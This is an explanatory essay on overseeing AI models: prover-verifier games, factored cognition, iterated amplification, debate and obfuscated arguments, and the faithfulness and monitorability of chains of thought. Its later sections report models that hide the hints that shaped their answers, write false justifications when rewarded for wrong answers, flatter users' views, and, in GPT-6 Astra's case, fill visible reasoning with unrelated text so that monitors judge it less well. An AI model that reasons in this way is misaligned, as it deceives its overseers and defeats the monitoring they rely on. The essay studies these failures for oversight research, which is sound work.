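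The sneaky role prevents the verifier from relying on superficial signs of quality, because the prover soon learns to imitate them. Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution and no prover can make it accept an incorrect one. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computation worked well, one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

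Over the rounds, contractors got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only for correct answers.

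Kim and Lee avoid nearly all of this loss by using two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that the verifier can check. On a similar set of problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while an ordinary prover-verifier game scored 22.3%. The last figure may overstate the loss, since Kim and Lee suggest that their ordinary prover also suffered from having no room to reason before writing its proof. They ran no tests with people, so they haven't shown that the translated solutions are easier for a person to check.

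The translator counts as "faithful" if it keeps the solver's final answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. It does not have to preserve the solver's reasoning. In both versions, the inspector learns whether a solution is correct but may learn nothing about how the model found it. That is enough for a mathematics problem but not for a loan refusal, where the bank has to disclose its actual reasons.

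### When a model only looks clear

All these methods depend on a measure of clarity, and a model can score well on it without being clear. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate models are auditable, and that an inspection passes 90% of those and 20% of the others. It then passes 9 auditable models and 18 others, so two thirds of the models it passes are not auditable. Training a model to score well on the measure can be worse than using the measure to choose between models, because each training step moves the model towards whatever the measure rewards.

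A developer who selected for low leakage among the four concept bottleneck designs compared in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) would have picked the one whose concepts explained least. An energy-based model had the best scores, 0.0017 on one measure and zero on the other, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for a standard concept bottleneck. It predicted the answer from the image and bypassed its concepts, so there was almost nothing to leak. Similarly, Madsen and colleagues could have raised their 87.6% to 100% by deleting the remainder e, which would have forced everything through the labelled and unlabelled concepts. They kept the remainder because the model performed worse without it.

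Kirchner and colleagues tested the objection almost directly by training provers only to convince the verifier, with no reward for being right. In each round, training continued until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. The verifiers generally became harder to fool from round to round, but people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. This is weak evidence because the study with people had design flaws, but it suggests that the main method worked because the researchers knew the correct answers, which an auditor of a loan decision or a long-range plan usually doesn't know.

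Weight-sparse models do better under strict testing, though much of their apparent clarity also disappears. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect, leave little of that effect elsewhere, and apply to no more than half of the text. They scored the rules first on the text they came from, then on new text, and finally on ten more samples, on which a weight had to pass reliably. The models tested included a sparse and a dense model by Drori, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model.

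| Share of nonzero weights that passed | Same text | New text | Ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's sparse model looks less than twice as clear as Pythia-70m on the first test, but it is 24 times as clear on the last. An inspector who read only the rules and the text behind them would have found a plausible meaning for about one in eight of Pythia's weights, and nearly all of those meanings would have been wrong or unreliable. The sparse models are clearer, but most of their nonzero weights still have no short description that passes all the tests.

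One way to tell real clarity from apparent clarity is to test an explanation on new cases. Another is to use it to predict a failure nobody has seen, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. The most direct test would be to plant faults. A tester could train 40 loan models with a readable design, half of which secretly penalise applicants from certain postcodes, and ask inspectors to find the faulty ones. A second group of inspectors would do the same with ordinary models of equal accuracy, given the same time and access. If the first group found 16 of the 20 faults and the second found 9, with equally few false alarms, the readable design would have made the models easier to audit. If both found 9, its concepts or circuits would have made the models seem clearer without helping inspectors find more faults.

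Among the experiments described here, the sneaky prover comes closest to this, but it plants errors in solutions rather than faults inside the model. Contractors caught fewer of those errors as training went on, although that result also comes from a flawed pilot study. For a concept bottleneck, a tester could train information about gender into the "sports" concept and see whether inspectors notice. For a sparse transformer, the tester could plant a rule that takes effect only in rare contexts, which a circuit extracted for a common task would leave out.

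Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because a fault made by editing a few weights is compact, while one learned from data, such as a preference for formal writing, may be spread across the network. Planting the fault by training on biased data would be more realistic. The tester should then continue training with the auditability measure included, because the model could learn to keep the fault while losing its visible signs. Developers also have to keep the planted faults out of training and model selection, because otherwise a model could pass the test by only appearing auditable.

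## How can a hard task be split into steps a person can check?

Factored cognition splits a hard task into questions that a person can judge, without changing the model. It is meant for the many tasks where nobody knows the right answer in advance. A tester who plants faults in a loan model can score the inspectors because the tester knows where the faults are. But a city that asks a model to choose between two transit system designs may wait ten years to learn whether the choice was good, and no single person can weigh everything that went into it.

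Ought, a research organisation, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, and you get its answer immediately. If each copy can call on 100 more, the two levels provide about 2,500 hours of work, although nobody works for longer than 15 minutes.

### Iterated amplification

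Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned a similar idea into a training method. A person and several copies of a model X work as a team:

- The person receives a question Q and asks a simpler subquestion, which a copy of X answers.
- The person asks more subquestions, each of which can depend on the answers so far, and then writes an answer to Q.
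- X learns to predict the team's answer from Q alone.
- The person starts again with the improved X.

To save the person's time, another model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it produces the training data for X. In the notation of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Amp(M) is a person answering questions with access to a model M, and each round trains a model to imitate the previous team:

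X_{n+1} ≈ Amp(X_n)

At first X answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone, and X learns to copy the person's answers to the easiest questions. The person can then use X's answers to tackle slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer too. The researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the next model imitates a tree of depth two, and that repeating the process should lead to a single model that imitates a very large tree.

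Suppose the city is choosing between a tram line and a bus network. The person at the top asks which design costs less, which is more useful, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question is split again. One copy estimates that construction would cost $900 million for the tram and $300 million for the buses, and another estimates that maintenance over 30 years would cost $400 million for the tram and $700 million for the buses. The totals are $1.3 billion and $1 billion, so the answer sent back up is that the buses are $300 million cheaper. For usefulness, one copy forecasts 9,000 passengers an hour at peak times, and another estimates that the tram could carry 12,000 an hour and the buses 7,000, so the answer sent back up is that the buses would be overcrowded.

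The person at the top has not read any building estimates or passenger counts, but still has to decide whether avoiding the crowding is worth 300 million dollars. Christiano and colleagues want X to learn value judgements like this one along with the facts.

Each round of training uses only one level of this tree. The copy that compares costs answers on its own, using what it has learned from earlier teams that split questions of that kind. The tree is gone once training ends, and Christiano and colleagues expect the finished model to reach its answers differently. They regard this as an advantage, because treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving its pieces separately. But an inspector who doubts the recommendation has no cost estimate to open and correct, unlike the bank, which could do this with its chain of three models.

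Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, X sees a rule σ for rearranging 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after many rearrangements. The split is

σ^{2k}(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

To find an item's position after 20 rearrangements, the team asks for its position after 10, then asks where an item in that position would be after 10 more. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of splitting per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a short program took the person's place, so the results don't show whether people can split real questions.

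### Supervising steps and supervising outcomes

Ought distinguishes process-based systems, in which people supervise the reasoning steps, from outcome-based systems, in which developers optimise for the final result. Suppose the bank rewards all three of its loan models whenever an approved borrower repays. The reader model might learn to record lower incomes for applicants from certain postcodes, because this prevents some bad loans. If the bank instead rewards the reader model for tables that match the files, recording a false income lowers its score.

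Step supervision requires someone who can judge every step. That person judges each step relative to its input, so a scorer gets full marks for processing a wrong table correctly. The system also misses what it could have learned from outcomes, such as an unexpected link between contract length and default.

Iterated amplification mixes the two. People supervise the splitting and combining, but X learns only from the answers that result.

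### The factored cognition hypothesis

These methods rely on the hypothesis that people can solve hard problems by combining small contributions from workers who know little or nothing about the whole problem. In one sense this is true of every problem a computer can solve. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that all such problems can be decomposed recursively, and that a model whose separate contexts each hold S tokens can solve problems that take up to exp(O(S)) steps. A model with a single context would need that context to be exponentially long.

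But if S is 30 and there are 2³⁰ steps, a person checking one step per second would need 34 years. The hypothesis matters for oversight only if people can find the decomposition, judge its steps and have time to check enough of them.

A failed attempt does not refute the hypothesis, because someone may find a better way to split the task. There would be strong evidence against it if accuracy stopped rising with deeper trees on tasks that a person can do by looking at the whole, even though the workers answered their own questions well. One sceptic suggested testing whether people who don't know a subject, with 30 minutes each, could together solve the hardest exercise in a textbook on it. The sceptic was 85% confident that Ought would not manage this.

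One reason for such doubt is that finding the right subquestion may take most of the effort. Someone stuck on a proof usually lacks a promising next question, and finding one is hard to delegate. The transit example avoids this difficulty because planners already know to ask about cost and capacity.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought (2020) tested the hypothesis with people instead of machine learning. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued that the claim was true, even if it was false, using subclaims backed by short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

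Each judge saw only one step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations, and others saw the main claim with its subclaims, which they had to assume were true. At least four people estimated how likely each step was to be valid, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

The analysis covered 49 reviews and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When judges saw the full trees, their combined verdicts were right for 69% of claims. Together they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims but only 1 of the 25 false ones. With trees that had quotations but no subclaims, the combined verdicts were right for 65% of claims, which is too close to 69% to establish that the subclaims helped.

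Even 69% is optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-off for a valid step after seeing the results. A different choice lowered accuracy to 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

Many true claims failed partly because every step had to pass, so each added step gave the judges another chance to reject a valid argument.

Other failures occurred because the judges couldn't see the full review. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Details throughout the review made this clear, but the second expert could not find a short quotation that did. In other cases, a subclaim lacked a crucial piece of evidence, and the second expert could not point this out using only quotations.

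### Summarising a book from summaries

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) split up the task of summarising a novel, which takes people many hours to check. A fixed procedure cut the novel into short passages. A version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. People wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, always judging a summary against the passage or summaries it was based on. Training rewarded each summary separately, so the model gained nothing from writing a misleading chapter summary that improved the final one.

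This made supervision affordable, since having somebody read the whole book for each example would have cost over 50 times as much. It also let a reader who doubted a single fact in the final summary trace it down the tree to the original passage.

For the main test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of it out of seven. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and more than 15% scored five, but their average score was well below that of summaries written by people. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

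Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps, because mistakes at each level carried through to the final summary. Training on the entire tree worked no better than training on its first branch. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model summarized this as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance. Someone who checked the summary against that passage alone might well have approved it.

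### Arithmetic in small steps

Arithmetic should suit decomposition better, because the steps are known and each is easy to check. EleutherAI, a research group known for open language models, asked GPT-3 to evaluate nested expressions such as 2 × (4 − 1 × (2 − 4)), either directly or one operation at a time. A harder version used a function defined in terms of several copies of another function, so the number of subproblems multiplied at each level. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

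| Depth | Nested, in steps | Nested, direct | Branching, in steps | Branching, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 | 15.4 | 22.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Padding the direct prompt with spaces gave the model more computation before it answered but did not help, so the benefit seems to come from writing down intermediate results. However, a single mistake usually made the answer wrong, and accuracy fell quickly with depth.

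Worked solutions made no difference on MathQA, a dataset of multiple-choice word problems. The model scored between 20.8% and 22.5%, and guessing gives 20%. The hard part was working out which calculation to do, and the sample solutions often skipped that step.

GPT-3's scores are a poor guide to how well current models would perform. The experiments are more useful for showing that decomposition helps when someone can already specify the steps, and that errors in the steps build up.

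### Recursive models in 2025 and 2026

Splitting a task gives a model two more chances to make mistakes, when it divides the problem and when it merges the results. Suppose it divides a long list correctly 98% of the time, solves each half 90% of the time and merges correctly 95% of the time. It then succeeds about 75% of the time, which is a clear gain if it solves the whole list directly only half the time. On a shorter list, where it succeeds 95% of the time directly and 98% of the time on each half, splitting lowers accuracy to about 89%.

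*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) reports such a crossover with Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. The task was to join one letter from each word in a list. Splitting began to help once the list reached between 20 and 50 words if the prompt included examples of the same task, or between 10 and 20 words if it included only general examples. The model could correct mistakes while merging partial answers, but errors in the smallest pieces often carried through to the final answer.

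Newer systems let the model choose how to split its input. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a long document stays outside the model as data in a programming session. The model searches it, reads fragments and calls itself on the parts that seem relevant. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), when the small model GPT-5-mini was used this way, it outperformed the full GPT-5 on difficult long-input tests at a lower cost per query. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) reports that the method still worked well with a million tokens on OOLONG, a long-input test where models that read everything in one pass became much worse.

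These are substantial gains on tasks where the answer depends on material scattered through a long text. However, the comparisons measured performance, not whether a person could check the steps more easily. When a model writes its own decomposition, the steps may work well for the model but not for a person checking them.

Developers can also train a model to work recursively. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a model that marks a subquestion as a call and opens a new frame, where it sees only that subquestion. After answering it, the model passes the answer back and the frame closes.

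An inspector who has the full log sees a tree much like Ought's. Because the frames are separate, an answer can depend on text in another frame only if that text appears in the question or in a returned answer. But the parent frame never receives the reasoning behind an answer, so it may use a conclusion it can't check.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

If a tree is too large to check in full, a person needs help deciding where to look. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one model defends an answer and another attacks it. They narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it. For example, suppose one model submits a large change to a program and its opponent argues that one function gives a wrong result. The dispute might narrow to which version of a library the program uses, and the person can look that up without understanding the rest of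 the code.

This assumes that the attacking model can find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on such debates about physics questions, with people playing both sides. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

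A simple version uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. A quick test shows the opponent that the number isn't prime, so one of the claims must be false. Finding out which could require factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, who could recognise that factoring is hard. The physics arguments were more troublesome. A debater defending a wrong answer can build one by repeatedly picking a relevant subclaim that has about an even chance of being true and arguing for it. If ten such subclaims are independent, the chance that all are true is about 1 in 1,000. At least one is almost certainly false, but the opponent can't tell which.

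The judge can't reject all long arguments of this kind, because correct ones look similar. An honest debater may also need hundreds of steps, all of which have to hold, and a dishonest opponent can insist that there is an error somewhere. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking 20 steps at random finds the flaw only 2% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few. They think many important decisions have no such argument, and that this problem may also limit iterated amplification. An expert can be rightly confident from long experience but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can verify. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same gap for AI, where a computation may be short in the form a model uses but far too long to write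 out in a form people can judge.

### Prover-estimator debate

Debaters could avoid the problem by writing out the complete argument, but this gives up the main advantage of debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes what the opponent has to do. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges the last subclaim.

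In simplified form, Alice's reward for challenging a probability is

reward = s(v − p)

Here p is Bob's probability, v is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false, and s is +1 if Alice called the probability too low and −1 if she called it too high. In rounds before the last, v comes from Bob's estimates one level down, so Alice also gains from any inconsistency in his estimates. If Bob says 0.7 and Alice calls this too low, she gains 0.3 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.7 when it is false. If such subclaims are true 70% of the time, her average gain is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

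Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that one is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. This is enough to reject her conclusion, and Alice can't gain by challenging any single probability because she knows no more than he does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find such probabilities with not much more computation than Alice uses, provided each claim has only a few subclaims, because the computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims.

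A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a correct argument, so the protocol works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable. If each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must change with probability at most

ρ × ε

where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to change the result, so ρ is 4, and a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the claim. In a proof with 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100. A 1% doubt about each step could then mean that there is certainly an error somewhere.

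The theorem guarantees an honest prover with a stable argument an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^{d+1}, where d is the number of levels below the original question. With three such levels, this minimum is 1/256 for arguments as stable as the drug example and 1/100,000,000 for arguments as stable as the proof. The honest prover must also know the answers to all the subclaims. The paper's July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

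An unstable argument should lose even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post announcing the work, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods.

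Her caution seems right. The protocol protects the judge from being fooled, which is an advance, but its drawback is greatest for the long, delicate arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano. If the case for a new bridge design rests on 100 calculations that must all be correct, the protocol may reject a sound design. An engineer could make the argument more stable by adding independent tests of the finished structure, where such tests exist.

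The result also shows only that a good estimator exists, and training may not find it. Some developers already use a related arrangement for mathematics. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) cites large-scale training in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Proofs have unusually clear standards of correctness, so success there is only modest evidence that the arrangement would work for transit systems or loans.

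### Tasks that require seeing the whole

Some tasks are hard because each piece of evidence means little on its own. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which resentment builds through many small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme never reaches the summary of the whole book. Ought found the same difficulty in reviews that praise a film without saying it is good. One paragraph described a character's series of small humiliations, and no single sentence conveyed the reviewer's approval.

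Giving workers more context helps to some extent. Wu and colleagues included summaries of earlier passages with each new one, but these could still omit a detail that became important only later, as often happens in mystery novels. Models have less need to work from fragments now than they did in 2021. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, while many current models accept 128,000 or more, enough for a fairly long novel, and recursive models can return to the original text when a later discovery makes an early passage relevant. But a person checking their work still has limited time, so a theme that a model finds by reading the whole book may be hard to confirm from a few extracts.

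Useful observations can also get lost because nobody asked for them. A worker estimating construction costs for the tram might notice that the route crosses land that floods. If asked only about cost, the worker might report a slightly higher figure without mentioning the flooding. The person at the top would then not know to ask how often floods would close the line.

Checking loan applications one at a time can miss signs of fraud that show up only when the applications are compared. Suppose 30 applicants submit payslips from small employers, and each payslip matches its application. An inspector who checks each file separately approves every step without noticing that all the payslips have the same misspelled street name. The bank could add a step that compares payslips across files, but first someone has to suspect that the applications are connected.

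## Do the written steps show how the answer was reached?

A person who checks every step in a tree of subquestions has checked only what the model wrote, which is of limited use if the model reached its answer in some other way.

Written reasoning can mislead an inspector in two ways. A model may ignore the steps and give the answer it would have given whatever they contained. The reasoning can also be biased, if something it never mentions, such as a hint in the question, pushes the model towards an answer and the steps then justify that answer. Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning appears to have been biased in this way when the model approved loan applicants with a minority religion more often but rarely cited religion.

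### Testing for ignored and biased reasoning

Suppose a model has to work out (2 + 3) × 4, writes 5 × 4 as an intermediate step and answers 20. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes two ways of getting there. With e₁ for the problem and e₂ for the written step, they are

stepwise: answer = f₂(e₂)
skip-step: answer = f(e₁)

A stepwise model calculates the answer from the written step alone, while a skip-step model ignores the step and calculates the answer from the problem. Both write the same correct text, so a reader can't tell them apart. But if a researcher replaces the step with 6 × 4, the stepwise model answers 24 and the skip-step model still answers 20.

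Two common tests apply this idea to ordinary questions. In a truncation test, researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and ask for the answer. If the model gives its eventual answer 60% of the time with no reasoning, 80% with half of it and 100% with all of it, the average shortfall from 100% is 20 points. A larger shortfall means the answer depended more on the text. In a corruption test, researchers insert a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and count how often the final answer changes.

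An unchanged answer is not always a bad sign, since a model that knows the capital of France doesn't need three sentences of reasoning to name it. The effect of a mistake can also depend on where it appears in the reasoning. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps at different positions to find the position that most influences the answer, which it calls the reasoning horizon. Like many such studies, it uses only questions that the model answered correctly, whereas an auditor usually investigates a decision that went wrong.

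Tests for bias change the question rather than the reasoning. Researchers add a hint that points to a wrong answer and measure how far accuracy falls. If accuracy drops and the reasoning never mentions the hint, the stated reasons can't fully explain the answer.

### Chain of thought compared with subquestions

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used these tests to check whether splitting a question makes the written reasoning more faithful. It tested only one model, which shared its base with Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic chatbot. The numbers are therefore out of date, but the study is still the most direct test of the idea.

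They took 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets, 1,200 in all. Two of the datasets, HotpotQA and StrategyQA, call for several facts or steps. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. The model answered in three ways:

- With chain of thought, it reasoned step by step in one continuous text and then answered.
- With decomposition in one context, it wrote a subquestion, answered it and went on to the next, with the original question in view throughout.
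- With factored decomposition, it wrote a list of subquestions, and separate copies of the model each answered one without seeing anything else. The model could revise the list in light of the answers. Once it had enough, it answered the original question with all the subquestions and answers in front of it.

One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In the factored version, one copy of the model gave 1996 for The Shins, another gave 2004 for Paramore, and the model answered yes.

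| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Truncation sensitivity | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a corrupted step (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy in a biasing context (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Factored decomposition did best on all three measures of faithfulness and worst on accuracy. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model's accuracy was 79.7%. Chain of thought raised this by 6.3 points and factored decomposition by 2.1.

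The single-context version is harder to rank because its answers changed three times as often as those of chain of thought after a mistake, but it was also more vulnerable to bias. Radhakrishnan and colleagues put it ahead of chain of thought overall by averaging the measures, and they make no claim about which measure matters most. A bank worried about hidden discrimination would care more about the last row of the table, where ordinary chain of thought does better.

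That row averages two tests with very different results. In one, the correct choice in every worked example was "A", which might bias the model toward answering "A" again. This hardly affected any of the three methods. In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer while claiming to be curious about the model's view. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with decomposition in one context and 9.2 with factored decomposition. Factored decomposition's advantage in the table therefore comes mainly from the test with the user's suggestion. Half of the questions had only two choices, which probably distorted the size of the drops.

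### Why separate contexts helped

Suppose the user adds "I think the answer is no" to the question about the two bands. A copy of the model that sees only "When was the band Paramore formed?" can't adjust the date to please the user, because it can't see the user's opinion. In a single context, the model can see the opinion while it writes every subquestion and answer.

The question-and-answer format alone did not protect against the suggested answer. The model lost 16.6 points when it answered from worked examples without any reasoning, less than with either single-context method. Perhaps writing at length gave it more chances to justify the user's choice.

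Another probable reason separate contexts reduced ignored reasoning is that later subquestions often repeat an earlier answer word for word. The final answer also often follows plainly from the sub-answers, as when they are two dates. The effect was smallest on the elementary science questions, many of which the model could presumably answer without help.

In another test, users described their political or philosophical views before asking a related question. A model unaffected by those views should disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition and 4.7% with chain of thought. But it often reasoned openly about what the user would want to hear, so the higher rate shows that it flattered users less, not that its reasoning was more faithful.

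### Where bias can still get in

Giving each sub-question its own context limits the information used to answer it, but doesn't show how the model produced the answer. The copy of the model that gave the date 2004 may have recalled it reliably or guessed, and its workings are as opaque as those of a single model answering the whole question.

The first and last steps see the original question, but the copies in between see only their subquestions. The remaining 9.2-point drop must therefore have come from the choice and wording of the subquestions or from the final answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the sub-answers sometimes supported more than one choice and that the model picked one without explaining why. Some subquestions also failed because they made no sense out of context.

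A bank that factored its loan decisions this way would have the same two weak points. One copy could calculate that debts take up 35% of income without knowing the applicant's religion. But the model that writes the subquestions has the whole file and might ask about missed payments for one applicant and savings for another. The model that combines the answers might also judge the same 35% differently, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in one pair of applications. An inspector could compare the subquestions across applicants, but would have much less to compare in the final weighing.

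High sensitivity also has a drawback. A system that relies heavily on its sub-answers will follow wrong ones, and this is part of what the corruption test rewards. Even with factored decomposition, two thirds of the answers did not change when a step was corrupted. The mistake may not have mattered in some cases, and the model may have ignored it in others.

### What the measures miss

Later work has made these scores harder to interpret. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts altered reasoning into the output of recent reasoning models, describes silent corrections, in which a model moves from a false step to a correct answer without pointing out the error. This leaves a gap in the written reasoning. *RFEval* links these corrections to tasks where the model has to repair any local error before it can finish.

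Tests that count mentions of a hint have a different weakness. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For example, a hint that favours choice B might lead a model to examine B first, find a decent argument for it and stop. The argument does lead to the answer, so a corruption test would rate it as faithful. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful under other measures.

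Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure dependence between steps more finely. For each step, they identify the earlier steps it logically follows from, which they call its support. They then split the information that each step draws from earlier ones into two parts:

D = D₁ + D₂

D₂ comes from the support, and D₁ comes from everything else the model has written so far. The unfaithful share is D₁/D. Suppose a model writes that an applicant lives in a certain district, then lists the applicant's income and debts, and then concludes that the debts are too high. The income and debts are the support for that conclusion. If the sentence about the district also makes the conclusion more likely, that influence counts towards D₁. If D₁ is 2 bits and D₂ is 6 bits, the unfaithful share is 25%.

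On mathematics and multi-step questions, the model's predictions tended to be more uncertain when its final answer was unfaithful. The link between faithfulness and correctness was weak or inconsistent. *RFEval* similarly finds that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness, so a bank can't treat accurate predictions as evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones. Liu and colleagues' measure also holds the question fixed, so if the district appears in the application but not in the reasoning, D excludes its direct effect on the decision.

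### Reasoning models

The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 write much longer chains of thought than the 2023 model did, but these can still leave out something that influenced the answer. In April 2025, Anthropic gave two such models hints about test questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hints.

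Training may be part of the cause. *RFEval* compared two model families at successive stages of training. Training on example answers kept faithfulness about the same or slightly improved it, but adding reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers consistently lowered it. This kind of reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer even if the reasoning before it is incoherent. Prover-verifier games also reward reasoning that can be checked, but the model may have reached its answer another way.

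### Monitoring and the decline for GPT-6 Astra

A monitor, usually another model, needs only enough evidence to detect misbehaviour, so the written steps don't have to be a fully faithful account. A chain of thought that leaves out most of the arithmetic may still contain a plan to cheat. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called such monitoring a promising but imperfect way to oversee AI systems. They warned that it might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

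One threat to the written steps' value as evidence is that models might learn to control what they write in them. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and several universities told more than 13 models to follow rules in their chains of thought, such as solving a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most models managed this less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.2 used a forbidden word, noted the mistake and then used the word four more times. OpenAI presented the result as reassuring in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

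That reassurance held for about six months, until OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the flagship model it released in September. The card reports that, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such rules 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In one example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, with nothing in its visible reasoning related to the answer, and then answered correctly.

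OpenAI also tested how well a monitor could judge what Astra had done when nobody had told it to hide anything. In some of the tests, researchers added a hint to the task and the monitor had to decide whether the hint had affected the answer. The score combines two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. When the monitor had access to only the chain of thought, scores were lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. OpenAI calls the overall decrease substantial.

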